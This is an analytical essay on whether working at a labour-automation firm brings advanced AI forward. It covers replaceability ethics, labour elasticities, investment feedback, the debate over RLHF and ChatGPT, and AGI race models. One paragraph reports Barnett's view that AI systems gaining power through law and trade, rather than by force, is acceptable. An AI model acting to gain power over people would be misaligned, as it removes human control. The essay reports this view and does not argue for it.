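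Drago thinks deliberate choices brought general AI decades closer. His examples are Google's decision to publish the transformer, donors' decision to back OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, and the release of ChatGPT, which most people at OpenAI didn't expect to succeed. His evidence is that experts' forecasts have become much shorter since 2020, but this doesn't establish the size of the effect. Forecasts also shorten when people discover that a goal was already closer than they thought. Without those choices, somebody else might have released a popular chatbot a year later, and experts would then have shortened their forecasts a year later too.

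### Technologies that people held back

The founders' second step has to account for technologies that people seem to have refused. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams produce electricity nearly as cheaply. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, so many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to stop their spread. They accept that human cloning is a real exception, but say it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

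Nuclear weapons fit this account less well than the founders suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000. Treaties, alliances and threats seem to have kept many countries from getting the weapons for decades, though they didn't abolish the technology. AI may be harder to control, since governments can detect enriched uranium more easily than a copied file, but training the largest models requires big data centres, which are easier to find.

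Cloning also looks different if the question is when the technology arrives. One reader of the essay replied that delaying superhuman AI by even a generation might be very useful, because people would know more about how to build it properly. The same applies to US attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which the founders call a failure because the policy collapsed within five years. A policy that slowed dangerous AI for five years before collapsing would give safety researchers more time than most of them expect to get. This is a reason to question what counts as failure, but it isn't evidence that such policies work, because the founders don't show that the restrictions delayed the spread of encryption.

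The history of biology provides evidence on both sides. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules and the work resumed. The halt delayed the work by less than a year, and genetic engineering still became a large industry. Biological weapons support the founders' pessimism, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly expanded its programme.

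None of these lists is a fair sample. The founders mostly chose cases where restraint failed, their critics chose cases where it succeeded, and historians seldom write about products that nobody built. Drago also objects that the founders' claim can't be disproved, because whenever people have held a technology back, the founders can say it wasn't decisive enough. A proper test would have to classify technologies by expected advantage before anyone knew which ones people would restrain. On the available evidence, people have often delayed technologies but have rarely given up a very profitable one for good.

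### Choosing the form of AI

Drago mainly proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while they were too expensive to compete, and the industry learned to make them cheap. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that keeps people economically useful, such as models that act for one person and learn from that person's knowledge, or very capable tools for a single field. He thinks they must do this soon, because people who lose their jobs will have less money to spend on such tools.

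Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds personal models of this kind, so he has a business interest in his conclusion, as the founders do in theirs. His examples show that public money can bring a technology forward. They don't answer the founders' third step, because a solar panel has to compete with a coal plant, whereas an assistant that needs a person has to compete with a machine that doesn't. He admits that he can't guarantee success, but steering can be worthwhile even if full automation still comes. An engineer who makes safer designs cheaper than dangerous ones could have a large impact without changing when it arrives.

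Jan Kulveit also objected to the founders' view that humanity can't steer. He accepted that humanity coordinates badly today, but said it might learn to do better and that some people are building tools to help. In 2023 Barnett had suggested that people could use AI to foresee a gradual loss of human control and ask it how to limit the harm, and Kulveit complained that this was missing from the 2025 essay. Barnett answered that he still largely held his earlier view of what might happen. He said he had worded it badly, because he objects to AI systems seizing power by force but not to their gaining it through law and trade. Another reader thought Kulveit was relying on a change in civilisation that might take 100 to 500 years, when the problem was due in 10 to 50. That is a strong objection to hoping for a wiser civilisation in general, but people can pass a particular law or delay a particular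 product without one.

Kulveit also suspected that people who had staked their careers on automation would try hard not to see that they had a choice. Others replied that the founders had held similar views well before they started the company. Researchers in the social study of technology would go further than Kulveit. *Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) says that their field has conclusively rejected technological determinism, the idea that technology alone shapes society. But rejecting that idea doesn't refute the founders' main claim, which is that physics and economic incentives decide which technologies people build.

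### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if no technology is inevitable, a particular engineer may be easy to replace. Philosophers have discussed the excuse that someone else would do the work for decades, often using weapons research as the example. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Judged by results alone, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored George's integrity, the connection between what he does and what he most deeply believes.

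Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their consequences, and he thought people who use the excuse often overlook consequences such as the example they set for others. He also criticised the opposite attitude, which he associated with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's wish that if a lie must enter the world, it should not do so through him. Glover objected that someone who always refuses to take part in wrongdoing may leave the world worse than if she had taken part.

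In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one person's bowl, each has plainly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but everyone still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does his share of the harm even though nobody can perceive it. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who brings automation forward by a minute, because the minutes add up when thousands of engineers each contribute one.

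Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) covers a case that the bandits and their beans don't, in which someone else will take your place if you leave. Floodwater is about to drown a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. You could be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. If we credit each rescuer with an equal share, staying saves 25 people, which looks better than ten. But a hundred people live if you stay, and 110 live if you go. Parfit concluded that you should leave, because your share of a joint achievement doesn't measure the difference you make.

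Parfit also saw that this way of counting can excuse too much. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter changes whether he dies. Parfit held that each still acts wrongly, because together they kill him. Job applicants differ from the shooters because the next applicant gets the job only if the one before turns it down. Still, if every applicant declined, nobody would do the work. That supports persuading all of them to decline, as Ellen hopes to do with the laboratories, more than it supports one person's refusal.

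In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) applied this thinking to careers. His first example was a charity worker who is only slightly better than her replacement. He then argued that an engineer at a petrochemical company makes others worse off only if she causes more emissions than her replacement would. He defended taking such morally controversial careers to give the salary to charity, but he did not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, however many other candidates there might be.

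MacAskill's condition is harder to meet at Mechanize than it may look. Employers try to hire the most productive applicant, so the person who gets the offer is probably better at the job than her replacement would be. If the work does harm, her extra skill adds to the harm. A worried engineer who accepts the job and thinks her skill justifies the salary can't also reassure herself that she is easily replaced.

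The moral objections remain even if a replacement would do the work just as well. Most people would blame a getaway driver even if the gang had another driver ready. Drago makes this objection to the founders' determinism, and compares blaming incentives to saying one was only following orders. Counterfactual impact doesn't settle his objection, because it measures what a person changes, not what she is responsible for. An engineer can reasonably care about both, but a tiny impact doesn't prove that she is blameless, and feeling guilty doesn't prove that her impact is large.

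Perfect replacements are rare in practice. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn warned against using replaceability to justify work in harmful industries, because hiring is too opaque for anyone to be sure what a firm would have done otherwise. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed in a comment that people often misuse the idea. He wrote that his organisation had never claimed that replaceable workers have no impact, only that their impact is typically smaller than it appears.

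### How many workers one worker adds

When a person joins a field, pay there falls very slightly. In response, employers hire a little more and some existing workers leave, so the total number of workers rises by between zero and one. Economists can estimate the size of this increase.

Let E be the number of people employed in the field. Let d be the elasticity of demand, or the percentage by which employers increase hiring when pay falls by 1%. Let s be the elasticity of supply, or the percentage by which the number of people willing to work there falls when pay falls by 1%. Both are positive numbers. If one newcomer lowers pay by a small fraction x, employers create d × x × E new jobs and s × x × E existing workers leave. Together these must make room for exactly one person:

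(d × x × E) + (s × x × E) = 1

Hence x × E = 1/(d + s), and total employment rises by

d / (d + s)

If the elasticities of labour supply and demand both equal 1, one extra worker in a field of 1,000 would lower pay by 0.05%, employers would create half a job and half a worker would leave. These are averages. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that one extra applicant usually doesn't affect any firm's hiring, but occasionally leads a firm to hire again. If a thousand newcomers would create 500 jobs, each should expect to create half a job.

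The answer changes a good deal with the type of job. The elasticities in this table are illustrative:

| Type of job | d | s | Workers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and supply respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Workers can easily move to similar jobs elsewhere | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Workers strongly prefer this field | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| The number of posts is fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The employer hires everyone good enough at a set salary | Unlimited | 1 | 1 |

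Measured values are scarce and inconsistent. 80,000 Hours cites one study that puts the elasticity of nurses' supply to individual hospitals between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that puts it at 0.1. If d is 1, the number of nurses added ranges from 0.21 to 0.91. These studies concern single hospitals, not a whole field, but they show that calculating the result to two decimal places adds little. In his comment, Todd gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

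The last row of the table describes what Kuhn calls threshold hiring. His example is Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find, so one person who joins doesn't take a job from anyone else. A commenter who was evidently Christiano doubted that this would last. A firm sets its hiring standard by how much money a new employee would make for it, and that amount falls as more people join the industry. The firm will then raise its standard a little and reject somebody it would once have hired. Over several years, he thought, the result would be much closer to ordinary supply and demand.

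### Founders, rivals and grants

A junior engineer with common skills resembles the second row of the table. She and the people she competes with could all build coding tasks or write ordinary business software, so she might add about a fifth of a worker to the field. An engineer with the rare skills that Mechanize pays most for could add much more.

If Mechanize hires an engineer and wins a contract that Fleet would otherwise have won, Mechanize may grow by a whole worker while the industry hardly grows. To estimate the effect on AI, we should therefore count every firm that sells similar environments as part of the field. Demand for workers across the field already reflects how many environments laboratories will buy, so we shouldn't subtract the rivals' lost sales a second time.

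Founders don't fill a vacancy, so their impact is better measured by the change in the number of environments on the market. The same formula works if d measures how strongly the laboratories' purchases respond to price and s measures how strongly rival suppliers' output does. Suppose d is 1. If few rivals can expand, s might be 0.5, and two-thirds of what the new company sells is additional. If many can expand quickly, s might be 4, and only a fifth is additional. Starting Mechanize in April 2025 may therefore have mattered more than starting an identical company in late 2026 would. A founder's impact may also be temporary. If somebody else would have started a similar company a year later, she is responsible for about a year's head start and any lasting effects of it.

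How much a new hire adds to grant-funded alignment work depends on the funder's rules. Suppose a charity will pay for exactly five researchers at fixed salaries. A new applicant can't create a sixth post, so if she is hired, her impact on the charity's work is the difference between her and the best person it rejects. If the charity instead has a fixed budget and can vary salaries, it can hire about 1% more people when pay falls by 1%, which makes d equal to 1. Alignment researchers who care strongly about the work won't leave over a small pay cut, so s may be low and she might add 0.8 of a researcher. If the charity has money left because it can't find anyone good enough, she adds nearly one researcher. 80,000 Hours gives the charity evaluator GiveWell as an example of an employer whose needs are so specific that one more hire increases its staff by nearly one.

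An applicant for an alignment post should therefore ask the funder what it would do with the money if she declined. Her impact differs greatly depending on whether the funder would hire the runner-up or leave the post empty, even if she would do the same research in both cases.

### What the displaced person does

The formula counts workers in only one field, but people who don't get a job there work elsewhere. Suppose an engineer takes a job at Mechanize that would otherwise have gone to an equally good candidate. Mechanize is no better off. But AI companies as a whole gain an engineer if the other candidate spends the next year building models at a lab, and nobody if he stays at a bank. Her choice therefore affects AI more if her replacement would have come from another AI company than if he would have come from outside the industry.

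A person displaced from one job may displace somebody from another, who then displaces somebody else. If workers were perfect substitutes and every employer could adjust freely, it would hardly matter where this chain began, because the economy would end up with one more worker in whatever job was barely worth creating. The choice between labour automation and alignment work matters because the chain breaks where posts are fixed, skills are rare, and some people will do only certain kinds of work.

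The runner-up's motives are especially important when someone takes a job in alignment. Suppose a charity has one post, and its best applicant would produce 10 units of useful safety research a year, while the runner-up would produce 8. If the best applicant takes the post, the charity gains 2 units compared with hiring the runner-up. If the runner-up is determined to work on safety and produces 5 units in a post elsewhere that would have stayed empty, her acceptance adds 7 units in all. If he leaves research to teach mathematics, it adds only 2. If he mainly wanted to work with large models and joins a laboratory's capability team, it adds 2 units of safety research but also gives that team another engineer.

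## Does revenue from automation bring advanced AI forward?

Automating ordinary office work could bring forward AI far more capable than today's, mainly through investment feedback, in which money from useful models pays for better ones. The size of this effect depends on how much of that money ends up funding better models.

### Where the money goes

Suppose a laboratory's coding model improves enough to earn it an extra $100 million a year. That revenue could bring advanced AI forward through a series of five steps, each of which can fail.

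1. The product earns more. If $60 million comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, the industry as a whole gains only $40 million.
2. Investors raise their expectations. They will do this only if the sales surprise them, because their plans already allow for the growth they expected.
3. The laboratory or its backers spend more on development. They could instead use the money to serve existing customers, cut prices or pay shareholders.
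4. The spending buys more chips, buildings and staff. If these are scarce, it may only raise their price or move them from one laboratory to another.
5. The chips and staff produce better models. Returns usually diminish here, so each doubling of spending buys a similar improvement although it costs twice as much as the last.

To use invented numbers, if the industry spends half of its $40 million on development and higher prices absorb half of that, only $10 million of the original $100 million pays for additional development. Investors' expectations can instead increase spending. If investors value a laboratory at 20 times its annual revenue, an extra $40 million a year raises its value by $800 million, and the laboratory can sell new shares to spend money it hasn't yet earned.

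The fourth link is the most likely to fail over short periods. Suppose factories can make only ten million AI chips this year, whatever anyone pays. If buyers spend 5% more, each chip costs about 5% more and they get no more chips. The higher price encourages manufacturers to build new factories, but that takes years, as do new power stations and grid connections. A factory that opens in 2029 matters little to someone who expects advanced AI in 2028, but it does matter to someone who expects it in 2045, as Erdil did when he helped to found Mechanize.

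Mechanize's sales don't add to total investment in AI if laboratories pay for them from existing budgets. A laboratory that buys $10 million of coding tasks and $10 million less of chips spends the same total. The feedback from revenue to investment depends on how much the tasks increase the laboratory's actual or expected revenue from its models.

### Revenue and expectation

AI laboratories' revenue has grown rapidly. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025*. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that it had passed $40 billion. Reuters reported the same month, relying on a single source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

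Spending on data centres is much larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 was about a twentieth of what the four firms spent that year. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was about a seventh of the four firms' planned spending for the year. The comparison is rough because the four firms also build for their own products and for ordinary cloud customers.

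These figures suggest that expectations of future revenue drive most of the investment. The four firms earn enough from advertising, software and cloud services to build long before AI pays for itself, and a data centre started this year will do most of its work in later years. But current AI revenue also shapes those expectations. If the laboratories' sales had stayed at their 2024 level, the firms would find it much harder to persuade shareholders to accept a $725 billion plan. An engineer whose work helps a coding model to sell may therefore increase investment more by raising shareholders' confidence than by bringing in cash.

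Laboratories spend far less on environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That would be about a quarter of 1% of what the four firms spent on capital in 2025, and the leaders may not have approved it. Fleet's growth to more than $60 million of annualized revenue is firmer evidence that the market is growing quickly from a small base. A small market can still matter if its products make expensive chips more useful. If $1 billion of good tasks made training on $100 billion of chips 2% more effective, they would help as much as another $2 billion of chips.

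### RLHF and ChatGPT

The most detailed public argument about the size of this feedback took place in early 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his earlier work on RLHF. He thought it still added little to AI companies' revenue, since a model trained to copy good examples was almost as useful. He expected that other people would have developed the method without him as it became more valuable.

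Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of it to RLHF.

Christiano offered other explanations for ChatGPT's success. Anyone could try it easily, and OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas it had sold GPT-3 mainly to software developers. The underlying model had also improved greatly since GPT-3, which few people had noticed. He thought that supervised learning on good conversations would have had much the same effect, and that people would eventually have discovered how capable language models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

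OpenAI had released two models that offered a partial test of the effect of RLHF. It trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen found a real but modest improvement. Other readers noted that OpenAI might also have used different data for the two models, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. It also measured performance on ordinary tasks, while Habryka thought the main advantage of RLHF was making a chatbot easier to control, for example by stopping it from saying things that would embarrass its owner.

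A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile to some users, which seemed to support Habryka's view. Another reader guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded from this that the alternatives to RLHF couldn't produce a chatbot worth selling. Someone else replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. This evidence was weak because there was no public account of how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

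### Whether others would have built RLHF

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, somebody else might soon have developed the technique. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expected he would have tried RLHF or something equally good.

Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had argued that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted evidence of teams working on RLHF at organisations that Christiano hadn't influenced. He knew of none at laboratories focused on capabilities except Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also thought the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was evidence against RLHF being inevitable. He put the delay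 at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years.

If RLHF was as valuable as Habryka believed, companies had a strong reason to develop it, and some would surely have copied any competitor that did. But they had the same reason before ChatGPT and hadn't acted on it, perhaps because nobody knew how much such a product could earn. This makes a head start of many months plausible, but not one of many years.

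Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had no net effect. Christiano replied that by the same reasoning, building larger language models wouldn't matter either, since somebody would have built them eventually. "Doing things sooner matters a lot", he wrote, and he thought this was the main effect of most science and engineering. In a later note, he guessed that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had moved powerful AI only a few days closer. He called this a wild guess, but few people have estimated how much their own work affected when powerful AI arrives.

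### Was ChatGPT worth $10 billion?

Habryka supported his $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, including both new companies and internal spending at Google and Microsoft. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that products such as ChatGPT might explain half of the variation. That made $50 billion to $125 billion attributable to such products, so ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion.

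One reader thought the total was too high. If each of four large companies invested $50 billion in 2023, with two dollars of capital for each dollar of salary and average pay of $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of only 100,000 to 200,000 staff. The reader guessed that the four companies invested about $50 billion combined. In that case, $10 billion would have been a 20% increase, but Habryka's calculation would also have attributed a smaller sum to ChatGPT.

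Christiano replied that he hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, a figure he was probably happy to accept. He estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

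Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the added money by three to five because he expected much of it to go directly into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition much more intense. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives only 3 to 10 weeks, so the rest of Habryka's estimate has to come from the other considerations.

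The multiplier came from Habryka's guess that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applying AI. If a dollar spent on applying AI has a weight of 1 and a fraction *a* of existing investment goes into AGI research, the average existing dollar has a weight of 1 + 9*a*, and a new dollar for AGI research counts for 10/(1 + 9*a*) average dollars. This multiplier is five when *a* is about 11%, three when *a* is about 26%, and 1.8 when *a* is 50%. It has therefore probably fallen since 2023 if a larger share of AI spending now goes into the most capable models.

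Christiano had objected earlier that Habryka's way of assigning credit couldn't work in general. If ChatGPT got credit for $10 billion, OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and many other causes would deserve similar credit, and together they would explain far more than the whole variation in AI investment. He later partly withdrew this objection, because only variances, not effect sizes, have to add up to the total.

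The variance of a quantity is the average of its squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If 100 independent events are each equally likely to raise or lower investment by $10 billion, each has a variance of 10² = 100, measured in squared billions. Together they have a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of $100 billion. Their effects add up to $1,000 billion if we ignore the signs, but in practice most of them cancel out. A standard deviation of $100 billion is therefore consistent with a hundred causes of this size, while simple addition would allow only ten.

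Habryka agreed that he had been doing this part of the calculation slightly wrong. If his $50 billion to $125 billion is a standard deviation, a $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% and 4% of the variance, rather than 8% to 20%. That makes his figure easier to believe but doesn't show that it is correct. Splitting the variance this way also requires the causes to be independent, and ChatGPT's success wasn't independent of good chips or of GPT-3.

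In February 2023, analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. The user count was good evidence that the product was popular, but it didn't show much about how long people would have taken to notice language models without it.

All these figures are now out of date. Capital spending by four firms alone exceeds Habryka's highest guess for the whole industry in 2023, and an extra $10 billion would be only 1.4% of what those firms plan to spend in 2026. We can't tell how much of the increase since then ChatGPT caused, because investors have also seen models improve for years.

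### From spending to a shift in date

A simple model shows how much sooner a given amount of extra spending makes advanced AI arrive. Let I be yearly spending on AI, growing at a continuous rate g. Let s be the rise in capability when ln(I) rises by one, and let h be the yearly progress that doesn't depend on spending, such as progress from university mathematicians' useful ideas. Capability then rises by s·g + h each year.

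Now suppose that spending rises by a proportion x and remains that much above its previous path. Capability gains s·ln(1 + x) at once. Dividing this by the yearly rate of progress gives the time the industry would otherwise have needed to make the same gain, which is the shift in date:

Δt = s·ln(1 + x) / (s·g + h)

Spending grows by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, so g = ln(725/410) = 0.57. An extra $10 billion raises spending by 1.4%, so x = 10/725. If all progress depends on spending, h is zero, s cancels out, and the shift is 0.0137/0.57 of a year, or about 9 days. This is how long spending would have taken to grow by 1.4% without the extra $10 billion.

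Over such a small range, the effect is nearly proportional. A lasting rise of $100 million a year moves the date by about two hours, and a rise of $1 million moves it by 76 seconds. These figures would overstate the effect of revenue earned by an engineer's employer, because they count only money that gets through the first four links.

The next table shows how much shift the same 1.4% rise causes at different growth rates. In the last column, other sources provide as much progress as 77% growth in spending would.

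| Growth in spending | Shift if all progress depends on spending | Shift with other progress |
|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 9 days | 4 days |
| 30% a year | 19 days | 6 days |
| 10% a year | 52 days | 8 days |

Extra money brings advanced AI forward by more when spending is growing slowly, because the industry would have taken longer to reach the same level of spending without it. If growth is slow because investors have lost interest, an extra $10 billion can buy many idle chips. But if it is slow because the world has run out of chips or electricity, the money will mostly raise prices, and the 52 days in the table will be far too high. The formula assumes that an extra dollar buys as much as an average dollar, so if only a third of the extra money buys anything new, the shift falls to about a third of the calculated figure.

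The formula gives results very close to Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks, although he was writing about a much smaller industry. If spending grows by 77% a year and other progress is equally important, a lasting 2% rise in spending brings advanced AI forward by about 6 days, and a 5% rise by about 16. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would require a much larger effective increase in spending or a strong feedback effect.

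A one-off rise in spending, such as one caused by excitement about a product, would bring AGI forward much less than a lasting change in what investors are willing to pay. If capability depends on everything the industry has ever spent, and that spending has always grown at 77% a year, the total would be about $1.67 trillion by the end of 2026. An extra $10 billion in that year alone would add 0.6%, enough to bring AGI forward by just under four days if it were due then. If AGI were due two years later, the total would be about three times as large, and the same $10 billion would bring it forward by little more than a day. If chips wear out or become obsolete, the effect would be smaller still.

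The feedback can make either kind of rise more important. If AGI-relevant models arrive 9 days sooner, their revenue also arrives sooner, and some of it pays for further progress. Let f be the fraction of each shift that the feedback returns as a further shift. The total is

Δt × (1 + f + f² + ...) = Δt / (1 − f)

for any f below one. The 9 days become 11 if f is 0.2, 18 if it is 0.5, and about three months if it is 0.9. Each round takes time, however, because a laboratory has to release the model, collect the revenue, buy the chips and train the next one. If f is 0.5 and AGI arrives after only the initial shift and two further rounds, the total is about 16 days.

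Nobody has measured f. It counts only money that investors wouldn't have spent anyway, so a large reported return on AI products doesn't show that f is large. If investors already expect automation to succeed and are buying every chip they can get, f could be close to zero even while revenue grows very fast.

### A product that arrives months early

Some critics claim much larger shifts. The commenter who argued in 2023 that competition from Anthropic had hurried OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, and had led, or soon would lead, to two significant product features that wouldn't otherwise have appeared. He based this mainly on his belief that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a rival.

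The post's author replied that releasing a product earlier doesn't bring advanced AI forward by the same amount of time. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have carried on working. Well-funded laboratories could have worked at nearly full speed until GPT-4 appeared, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive. Politicians would also have noticed AI later, which matters to anyone who hopes that regulation will slow it down.

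They disagreed partly about how investors respond. One possibility is that money and talent arrive a fixed time after excitement begins, so releasing ChatGPT three months sooner would bring the money three months sooner. Another is that investors respond to the best model they can see, so they would have invested as much after GPT-4 whenever ChatGPT had appeared. The author expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

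Even if the money arrived three months sooner, AGI would come less than three months sooner if some progress doesn't depend on money. If half of progress comes from spending, bringing all spending forward by three months brings AGI forward by six weeks. The commenter thought three months was a minimum, because earlier investment, demand for chips and hiring would compound. To make up the difference, each shift in spending would have to cause a further shift at least half as large. The author saw no reason for the total to exceed three months, because the releases that attract money and talent would almost certainly all have happened before advanced AI anyway.

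The author worried more about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022 than in 2023, when ChatGPT had already attracted attention. The same point applies to Mechanize. In 2022, investors could learn from a surprising product that language models were worth far more than they had thought. Investors who have seen OpenAI's revenue pass $40 billion will learn less from another good coding model.

### Epoch's model of investment and automation

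Economists can also build the feedback into a model of the whole economy. Epoch AI, where Besiroglu and Erdil still worked, published *GATE* (2025) a month before Mechanize's launch. It has three parts that form a loop:

- Investment buys chips and data centres and pays for research on hardware and software. Together these determine effective compute, the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.
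- Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and how many digital workers are available to do them.
- Those workers add to output, and the economy consumes part of the output and invests the rest, including in more AI.

*GATE* also includes several factors that can slow the loop. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to add chips and other capital quickly than gradually. Tasks that AI can't yet do can hold back the whole economy, because faster coding is worth less if people still do the rest of the job at their old speed. Users can also set limits on energy, hardware efficiency and fixed resources such as land.

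The model starts from an imaginary planner, not from laboratories' revenue. The planner chooses investment to maximise the present value of people's consumption and, in the basic version, knows in advance what AI will be able to do. A product like ChatGPT therefore couldn't surprise the planner or affect its confidence. Only a real improvement in technology or resources would change the investment path.

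An optional addition to *GATE* comes closer to the case of Habryka and Christiano. Investors in this version are uncertain how much computing power automation requires, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. If they think automation has a 20% chance of paying off and a successful product raises this to 25%, their expected payoff rises by a quarter. An investor who spends in proportion to that payoff will also spend a quarter more, even if the product has earned very little. These numbers are invented, but a visible success could raise investment in this way by far more than its sales would.

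Epoch warned that *GATE* leaves out the quality and supply of data, Mechanize's product. *GATE* also treats software progress as a single number and gives workers a fixed set of tasks. Another optional addition covers externalities, but only positive ones like those in Nordhaus's estimate. Someone who fears a catastrophe could use the model to estimate how investment affects the pace of automation, but not to decide whether a faster pace is good.

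### When several laboratories race

The effect of revenue on AI risk also depends on how laboratories spend the money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each split limited resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first. Spending more on safety slows a firm down but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe if it wins.

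In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and a catastrophe is more likely once it does. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns negative, but firms keep racing.

An example with invented numbers shows why a firm would do this. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A firm that lets a rival win faces the same risk of catastrophe but has no chance of the prize, so it can expect −0.4 × 200 = −80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than let a rival win. Dziuda gave the same explanation in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school.

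More money per firm always brings AGI forward in this model. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of it on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. In some cases, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore favour limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough resources for both speed and safety, rather than restricting computing power. A firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach may lead its rivals to slow down.

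*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the incentive to hurry. In its model, safety work uses a developer's time and computing power, and developers undervalue waiting because they fear coming second. As evidence, the paper cites laboratories that closed their safety teams. Those closures fit the model, but a company can also close a team because managers quarrelled or because it wants to spread the work across other teams.

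In both models, safety and speed compete for the same resources. That assumption fits a long test before release better than it fits RLHF, which made AI systems easier to control and easier to sell. If revenue encourages laboratories to develop more methods like RLHF, some of the money that speeds up their work will also make their systems safer. But the methods customers pay for may not be the ones that prevent a catastrophe.

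By selling environments to several laboratories, a supplier such as Mechanize may increase what all of them can spend. It may also help a smaller laboratory stay in the race by selling it training tasks that it couldn't have made itself. In the Chicago model, keeping another competitor in the race increases the risk if the industry's total resources stay the same, while making competitors richer increases it only above the critical number. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above that number, because the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much each laboratory thinks it would gain by winning.

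## Does automating software work speed up AI research?

An accounting model and a coding model could earn a laboratory the same revenue but bring advanced AI forward by different amounts. The accounting model would do so mainly through the investment feedback, which may take years if new chip factories have to be built first. Laboratories employ few accountants, so faster bookkeeping does almost nothing for their research. A coding model also adds to the research feedback, because laboratories employ many programmers, who can start using it as soon as it is ready. When Mechanize chose software engineering as its first target, one EA Forum user wrote that the company now looked even more irresponsible.

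### From better code to better models

The research feedback works roughly like this:

1. A laboratory trains a model on coding tasks, and the model becomes a better programmer.
2. Researchers use it to write the code for their experiments and to find faults in it.
3. Because they spend less time on code, they can test more ideas each month.
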